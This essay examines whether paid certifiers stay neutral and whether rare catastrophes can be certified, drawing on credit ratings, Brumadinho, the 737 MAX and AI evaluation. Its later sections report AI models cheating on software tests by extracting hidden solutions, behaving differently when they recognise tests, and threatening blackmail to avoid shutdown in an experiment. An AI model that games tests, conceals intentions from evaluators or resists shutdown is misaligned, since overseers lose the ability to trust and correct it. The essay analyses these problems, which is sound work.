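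Whatever the motive, the companies' argument is a reason not to rely on their promises. If competition prevents a developer from committing to adequate precautions, another voluntary commitment will not solve the problem. Anthropic itself says in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that, until governments require this, independent auditors and standards bodies could review developers who volunteer.

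## Can a certifier paid by the firm stay neutral?

Under the Illinois law, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as companies already do with accountants, credit rating agencies and most product-testing laboratories. This arrangement is convenient because the firm wants the certificate and can give the certifier access to its records, but it also gives the certifier a reason to please the firm.

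People need certifiers when they can't see a product's quality for themselves. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that quality can be hidden. Some qualities, such as whether an AI system treats different groups fairly, become visible only after many observations. Others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system, can't be seen without inside information. But an outsider who can't see the quality usually can't tell whether the certifier reported it honestly.

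### How a certifier's reputation can keep it honest

A certificate is worth money only if people believe it, so a certifier that lies puts its future business at risk. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when this risk is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In his model, a producer arrives with one item to sell. Its quality can be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers would pay that much for it if they knew. They find out only after using the item, so without a certifier they pay the average, 0.5. A certifier can inspect the item for a fee and announce its true quality, or it can take a bribe to give a bad item a perfect grade. If it takes the bribe, buyers discover the lie when they use the item and never trust the certifier again. A new producer arrives each round.

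Suppose inspections cost nothing and the certifier charges 0.25, the most profitable fee for an honest monopolist. Half the producers pay for certification, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per round. Uncertified items sell for 0.25. A perfect grade would raise the price to 1, so a producer of worthless goods would pay a bribe of up to 0.75 for one. The certifier stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least 0.75 to it, or six rounds of average profit.

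If two certifiers split the business equally, each would need future profits worth twelve rounds of its own earnings to stay honest, because it would earn half as much but could collect the same bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification is easier to sustain with high fees and a single certifier. The fee may have to exceed what a monopolist would otherwise charge.

The same logic explains why producers don't vouch for themselves. Suppose ten producers take turns selling. A producer that lies about its own goods loses only its own future sales, which come once every ten rounds, while a certifier that lies for one producer loses the business of all ten. By Strausz's formulas, the producers can be trusted to grade themselves only if they value a dollar in the next round at 96 cents or more today. An outside certifier can be trusted if it values that dollar at about 85 cents or more.

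Certifiers can also limit the temptation to take bribes by publishing less detail. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise reports constrain the feasible bribes but may also reduce the certifier's profits.

After the Enron scandal, a US law restricted the consulting work that accounting firms could sell to the companies they audited. Strausz warns that this could backfire by reducing the future profits that an honest auditor has to protect. But those profits give the auditor more reason to be honest only if the public's distrust would end the consulting work; if the client can cancel it after an unwelcome report, they give the auditor more reason to be lenient. Strausz himself suggests that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was rewarded for favourable reports with other lucrative work.

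### What if nobody finds out?

Buyers in Strausz's model always learn the truth after one round. If they might not, the certifier has to weigh the chance of exposure:

expected cost of leniency = chance of exposure × future profit lost

Suppose a certifier expects $500 million of future profit and would lose all of it if the public caught it being lenient. One of its clients, which brings it $20 million of profit a year, runs a dangerous activity and will leave if it fails the inspection. Because the danger is a rare catastrophe, the chance that leniency is exposed is only 1 in 1,000 a year. If the certifier passes the client, it keeps $20 million that year and its expected loss is $0.5 million. Even if the leniency could be exposed at any time in the next thirty years, the expected loss would be about $15 million, which is still less than one year's profit from the client.

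Faults in a kettle, by contrast, show within months. If a false certificate has a 50% chance of being exposed, a certifier with $500 million of future profit at stake faces an expected loss of $250 million for the same $20 million gain. With those sums, reputation is enough to deter leniency whenever the chance of exposure is above 4%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the certifier would need $20 billion of future profit for its expected loss to match its gain.

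A certifier can respond to these incentives without being corrupt. Its engineers may know that refusing a doubtful case would lose the certifier a large client, and give the client the benefit of the doubt. Strausz observes that documented cases of capture are uncommon, but this does not prove that such leniency is rare, because leniency about a rare catastrophe would usually leave nothing to document.

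Even without a catastrophe, a whistleblower could expose a lenient certifier by publishing its emails, or a second inspector could do so by repeating its work. If a second inspector checked one in five certificates and could reliably recognise leniency, the certifier's expected loss would rise from $0.5 million to $100 million, which would deter it from passing the client.

### Clients who shop around

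A client that dislikes one certifier's answer can ask another. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model this problem for agencies that rate the risk of investments. In their model, the seller of an investment sees an agency's rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are sophisticated enough to suspect the agency's motives, while others trust every rating.

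An agency in this model inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation, the same comparison that the lenient certifier makes. Larger and repeat clients are therefore more likely to receive inflated ratings. Inflation is also more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

Shopping for ratings does harm even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency correctly identifies a bad investment 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. With one agency, the seller has a 20% chance of getting a good rating for a bad investment. With two, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and with five it is 67%. The seller publishes only the good ratings. Suspicious investors may wonder why only one agency's rating appeared, but trusting ones pay the full price.

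Bolton and colleagues find that, in a broad range of cases, society does better with one rating agency than with two, even though two ratings should tell investors more, because firms can shop for the more favorable rating. Strausz also prefers a single certifier, but because it would have more profit to protect. Neither model includes an important disadvantage of relying on one certifier for a rare danger, which is that nobody else would be looking for what it missed.

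When firms can shop around for a certifier, even a certifier that wants to be strict also has less reason to refuse them. If a $20 million client can get its certificate from a rival the following week, the certifier that refuses will lose money without protecting anyone.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether better incentives would help certifiers stay neutral comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid, and reported the effects in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

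Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for a false report. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

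The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
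3. **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also secretly re-checked some of the plants that had kept the old system, to find out how honest their auditors were. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

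Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some false reports remained, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while re-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise it separately.

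Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

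The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is because accurate reports changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

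Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 of benefits. They could not separate the effects of its four parts, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that national rules requiring environmental audits throughout India took effect on 29 August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules also provide for random assignment.

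### Would the Gujarat reforms work for rare disasters?

Random assignment and central payment should help with any kind of risk, because the client can no longer reward a lenient certifier or dismiss a strict one. They are easier to arrange in an industry with many qualified certifiers, and Gujarat had several dozen audit firms. If only three organisations understood a technology well enough to certify it, they would soon know every client, and a certifier might hope to work for a client later. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

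Re-checks would work only partly for rare catastrophes. A second team can establish whether the first one visited the site, ran the tests it described and reported all the results, which would catch the laziest and most dishonest certifiers. But the Gujarat re-checkers could also measure the pollution coming out of the plant. Nobody can directly measure a dam's yearly chance of collapse. It has to be estimated, and two honest teams could reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

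The accuracy bonus is even harder to transfer to rare disasters, because there is no true reading to compare with the certifier's estimate. The bonus would have to reward agreement with the re-checkers, so if everyone in a field made the same mistake, they would all earn it. A certifier that noticed a danger the others had missed would lose money for reporting it. Rewarding certifiers for finding specific faults that others can confirm might be better, although this would not measure the overall chance of a disaster.

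Finally, the reform relied on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. A truthful report about a dangerous AI model would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it. Changing how AI certifiers are paid, for instance by paying them from a common pool, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Many investors relied on a few rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to tell them how safe the claims were. The bank chose the agency, usually paid only if it used the rating, and could try another agency if it didn't like the result.

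Bolton and colleagues cite an investigation by the US financial regulator, which found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of a sample of deals backed by risky mortgages. A rating agency that offended one of them could lose many deals. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, so the agencies also had a lot to lose by turning down work.

At least some staff at the credit rating agencies knew that standards were slipping. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bolton and colleagues cite studies finding that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and that agencies rated the products of large issuers more favourably. But honest error explains some of the failure, because the agencies' statistical models were badly wrong about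 how many borrowers could default together.

From 2007 the agencies downgraded huge numbers of these securities, making it clear that the earlier ratings had been too high. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, but both remained leaders in the market. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that the agencies had no reason to behave differently, because the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, while stricter ratings would have lost them customers immediately.

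The threat of exposure can be even weaker than in the $500 million example. If exposure would cost the certifier only a tenth of its future profit, a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure is an expected loss of just $50,000. The rating agencies had few competitors, and many investors could buy only securities with a good official rating, so customers kept coming back even after the ratings had failed. Bolton and colleagues find that making sellers pay before they see the rating would remove the agency's reason to inflate it, but sellers could still shop around for the best rating unless agencies also had to publish every rating.

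### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, most of whom worked for the mine's owner, Vale, or its contractors. Months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company more than 150 years old, had declared the dam stable.

Brazilian rules required Vale to obtain regular declarations of stability. Vale chose and paid the inspector, and also gave TÜV SÜD consulting work. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another engineering company, Tractebel, had declined to certify the dam in 2018, and Vale replaced it with TÜV SÜD.

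TÜV SÜD's own engineers saw the problem. A dam's safety factor is roughly its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the verge of failing. The calculated factor was 1.09 for the kind of sudden collapse that later occurred, in which solid waste starts to behave like a liquid. Experts had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. They signed in June and again in September, after accepting a lower minimum.

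TÜV SÜD has denied responsibility for the collapse. The case is relevant to rare disasters because the dam's low safety factor did not make collapse certain. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who invented readings, the engineers only had to decide that a thin margin was acceptable. The dam would probably have stood for another year whatever they decided, but refusing to certify it would have immediately caused a dispute with an important client.

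The case also shows a limit of the reputation theory. TÜV SÜD had a worldwide business to protect, so by that theory it should have been willing to lose one mining contract. But a few engineers and managers in Brazil made the decision, and for them Vale was a large client. A certifier's reputation protects the public only if the people who sign its certificates also lose when that reputation is damaged, or if someone at headquarters reviews their hardest cases.

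### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid these employees, and they reported to Boeing managers, although the FAA supervised the arrangement. This is an extreme version of the firm-pays model because the certifiers are employees of their only client.

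The MAX had new software that could push the nose down without pilot input, relying on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. After the test, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the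 change in time.

The committee also found signs of pressure. Among the employees acting for the FAA who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. An employee who insisted on a fuller review could have put both goals at risk.

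A public body with no fee at stake can also discount a warning, especially when acting on it would be expensive. The FAA employed its certifiers directly but still bore some of the blame for the MAX. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

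### Why does Underwriters Laboratories work?

Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products, particularly electrical ones. Manufacturers choose UL and pay for its tests, yet people generally trust the mark. If being paid by the firm always made certifiers lenient, UL should have lost that trust long ago.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives two reasons for UL's success. First, fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894. They had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, so they wanted accurate tests, and UL earned its reputation while it answered to them. Second, the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people who would get hurt. They want safe products, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for a strict test.

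The insurers' role plausibly explains how UL became trustworthy, but not how it has stayed trustworthy now that manufacturers pay it. UL would have lost the reputation it earned in the 1890s if it had spent the next century certifying dangerous products. Weil's point about buyers must therefore explain most of UL's trustworthiness in the modern period, and it can be tested against other industries.

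Carbon offsets fit his explanation well. A company buys these credits to compensate for its emissions, for example by paying to protect a forest. The project's developer chooses and pays the auditor who confirms the benefit. If the project saves less carbon than promised, the buyer still gets the credit and the rest of the world bears the loss. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that over 80% of the credits issued might not reflect real reductions.

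The problem seems to extend beyond a few bad auditors. Coglianese and Giles examined 95 overstated projects registered with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary credits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of them. Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers deliberately picked known failures from 2,485 registered projects. That is a fair reason not to treat the 95 as typical, so the 64% figure is weak evidence of how often auditors are wrong, but it does show that the errors were spread widely among them.

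Credit ratings and the 737 MAX fit Weil's explanation less well. Investors bought the mortgage securities and lost their own money. Airline passengers bought tickets and lost their lives. In both cases the buyers were at risk, and the certifiers failed anyway. A second condition therefore seems necessary, that buyers or someone acting for them can find out about serious faults reasonably soon:

| Product or activity | Were buyers the people at risk? | Would serious faults soon come to light? | What happened |
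|---|---|---|---|
| Household electrical goods | Mostly | Often, because people use millions of them | The UL mark is widely trusted |
| Mortgage securities | Yes | Not while house prices were rising | Agencies inflated ratings |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers were | Only when a sensor failed in flight | Two crashes |
| Brumadinho dam | No | Only if the dam collapsed | Certified as stable, then collapsed |
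| Carbon offsets | No | Rarely, as nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | Many overstated projects |

The table covers selected cases, so it can't prove that either condition causes honest certification. No one has tested UL as rigorously as Duflo and colleagues tested the Gujarat auditors. Still, the pattern fits the reputation theory. If a certified heater has a dangerous flaw, some of the thousands sold will overheat within a year or two, and customers, insurers and retailers will hear about it. UL also visits factories unannounced to check that the goods still match the sample it tested.

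Buyers don't need to pay close attention to certification, because others do. Shops may refuse to stock an uncertified product, and American workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to have approval from a recognised laboratory. UL now competes with other laboratories, so a manufacturer can look for a lenient one. But the laboratories test against detailed published standards, which makes it harder for a lenient one to approve a bad product.

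UL has been less successful with a fault that stays hidden. A circuit breaker does nothing visible until the wiring is overloaded, when it should cut the power before a fire starts. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of UL-approved breakers to American homes. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL approvals deceptively. The buyers were at risk, and breakers were the kind of product UL knew best. The deception could last because most breakers seldom have to work in an emergency.

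Frontier AI lacks both conditions that help UL. Many of the people at risk are not customers, and the customers may not want a strict certificate. Scholl suggests that some customers would see light certification as a sign that a developer was concentrating on useful features. The most dangerous faults might also stay hidden for years, as in the dam and the circuit breakers. Weil would like insurers to hire the certifiers, as they did in UL's early days, but he concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than an auditor the developer pays.

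## Can anyone certify that a catastrophe is unlikely enough?

Even a certifier that did not care about its fees would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It can seldom do this by testing alone, because a very rare failure will almost never occur in a test of practical length.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a certifier tests a product n times and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the product fails with probability p in each, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is given by the rule of three:

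95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the certifier can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the product fails once, the certifier needs about 47,000 trials in total.

The rule works for years as well as for tests. The American reactors' 4,500 years of combined operation without a meltdown put the upper bound on a reactor's yearly risk at about 1 in 1,500. To show that the hypothetical firm's yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, someone would have to watch 3,000 such firms for a year and see no catastrophe.

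The trials must also resemble real use, because an autopilot that makes 30,000 perfect landings in calm weather may still crash in a storm. And the tester must be able to recognise a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply similar reasoning to airliners, whose critical systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target is not too strict, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But if an observer with no prior opinion of a system has seen it run for some period without failing, they should give it only an even chance of lasting that long again. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give the system an even chance of lasting another billion. Testing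 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Fixing the faults that testing reveals brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones appear first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier testing becomes weaker evidence of the repaired system's reliability.

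A developer's good record is weak evidence that its next product is very unlikely to fail. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success. That is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and the software marks the results correctly.

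### How other industries manage

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause the disaster, and estimate the probability of each part from tests and operating records. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and has two emergency pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If all of these failures are independent:

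yearly chance of losing all cooling = 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million

Nobody could have confirmed that figure by watching reactors. Suppose that 1 in 20 failures of the first pump has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the second. The chance of losing all cooling is about 1 in 2 million, which is 50 times that figure. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. A fault tree also leaves out any route to disaster that the analysts didn't think of.

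Aircraft designers rely on redundancy, so that another computer can take over when one fails. This works well against parts that wear out but less well against software mistakes, since identical copies contain the same mistakes. Some designers therefore have separate teams write different versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everybody, so the teams tend to go wrong on the same ones.

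Regulators have dealt with this problem in two ways. British nuclear guidelines did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate system. Aviation authorities kept the billion-hour target but excluded software faults from it, and certified software based on whether its developers had followed good practice. *Design for Validation* quotes a British official admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified.

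Littlewood and Strigini do not conclude that such software is dangerous. Some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but their makers could not have proved it beforehand. Reliability is easier to show in advance when designs are simple and change slowly, because experience with an old version is then good evidence about the new one.

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. The developer states a claim, such as that a plant is safe to operate, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. The method assumes that the smaller claims together establish the main one and that no single mistake would undermine several of them.

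OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its models. In November 2026 it engaged Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, to examine four related claims. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

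Suppose a check on each of these claims would miss 10% of dangerous models. If the checks were independent, all four would miss only 1 dangerous model in 10,000. But if 1 dangerous model in 20 could hide its intentions well enough to defeat every check, the combined miss rate would be at least 5%, or 500 times as high. Skill at concealment would make all four checks fail together, just as the flood disables both pumps.

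### Why AI is harder to certify

AI developers can run 30,000 tests cheaply, so the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle, but the tests are seldom representative. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon keeps searching for a request that works, and can then reuse it. If one request in a million defeats a model's safeguards, 30,000 random requests have a 97% chance of missing it, while a determined attacker may find it.

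In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, said such results are still among the best available evidence about safety. They can both be right, since the best available evidence may be too weak to support a claim about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

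Even counting the failures can be difficult. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden solutions. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

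Models also change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a stated version, use and set of conditions, and that a new version needs a new assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An annual audit could therefore approve a model that its developer had already replaced several times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests retesting whenever risk may have risen, including when a model gains new tools or when outsiders find ways to make it more capable.

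Some of the most serious risks arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. A model used inside the company might also try to corrupt the training of its successor. A certifier who arrives shortly before release would have to reconstruct the preceding months of development, and contracts often limit what outsiders may see.

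### When the model recognises the test

Unlike appliances such as kettles, AI models can often detect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's research, every model tested could reliably distinguish the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to.

Even a large number of clean tests can provide little evidence if the model recognises most of them as tests. Suppose a model behaves well in 30,000 tests but recognises 29,700 of them, and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 300 are informative, so the rule of three supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. In practice, the certifier would not know which 300 to count.

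Models do seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that reducing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and increasing it led to less. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026, it found no serious misconduct, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

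The problem appears to be growing, although measurements of it are rough. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so an outsider cannot use the 43% to correct the test results.

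Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on records of real internal use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that it also intends to keep other arguments that don't depend on tests alone. Both steps should help. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing any long-term goal beyond it. That is reassuring about today's models, but a certifier would need new evidence for each new model.

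Tests can exaggerate danger too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had blocked the model's other options one by one. The experiment showed that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but it didn't measure how often that would happen.

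### Three kinds of certificate

Because the chance of a catastrophe is so hard to measure, certifiers often check something easier. Their certificates may look alike to the public but support very different conclusions:

| What the certifier checks | What a certificate might say | What the public learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | This model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. | How dangerous the model is, if the estimate is sound | Whether the evidence can support such a small number |
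| The process | The developer tested and protected this model by recognised methods. | The developer took the usual precautions | Whether those precautions are enough |
| Compliance with the company's own plan | The developer followed its published safety framework. | The developer kept its word | Whether the plan was any good |

The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk would require a judgement about the outcome, whereas Responsible Care's auditors certified a process. Littlewood and Strigini warn in their follow-up that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable system, and that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

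A certificate of compliance is worth less if the company can rewrite its plan at any time, as Mowshowitz observes of Anthropic's policy. An auditor could have issued the same certificate before and after Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

The narrower certificates are still useful because an honest auditor can often give a definite answer. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help prevent misuse. An auditor who checked that the filters were running wherever the company said they were might have found the gap sooner, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

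### The right to say "insufficient evidence"

A certifier who can only pass or fail a model has no honest answer when the evidence is poor, because a pass implies that someone has shown the model to be safe and a fail implies that someone has found it dangerous. A certifier under commercial pressure would probably pass it.

METR (2026) gave a more useful answer when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but still judged Anthropic's case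 inadequate. If METR could only have answered pass or fail, it would have had to approve a weak argument or reject a conclusion it believed.

When a certifier finds the evidence insufficient, someone must still decide whether the developer may proceed. If the model goes on sale anyway, the developer has little reason to produce better evidence, but if every such finding blocks a release, the public may lose safe and valuable products. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when nobody can demonstrate the required level of safety, people could openly decide to accept a less strict target, as a political choice about risk. That is more honest than having a certifier claim precision it doesn't have.

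### How a certificate can make people less safe

A certificate can increase the danger even if the inspection makes each use safer. Suppose an inspection leads the hypothetical firm to fix a fault, which cuts the risk from each use of its product by 10%. If governments and customers then allow twice as much use because of the certificate, the total risk rises by 80%, and the expected harm goes from $1 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The extra use may be worth the added harm, but people who read the certificate as proof of safety would not know they were accepting more risk.

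False confidence can also discourage simple precautions. At Brumadinho, Vale kept offices and a canteen directly below the dam, and the mud struck at lunchtime. If the inspectors had refused to declare the dam stable, Vale would have had a strong reason to move its staff out of the way, even though nobody could have predicted whether or when the dam would collapse.

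## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI developers?

Frontier developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Evaluators have often had limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give a team of evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

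Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. This would meet the objection that a test just before release comes too late. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them, so each company has written its own terms.

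An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish and who can end the relationship. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, an evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need the company's permission to publish.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic selects its own evaluators and places each at one of three levels, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV:

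| Level | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Middle | More information | Its findings without approval, after redactions that it may publicly dispute |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the middle level |

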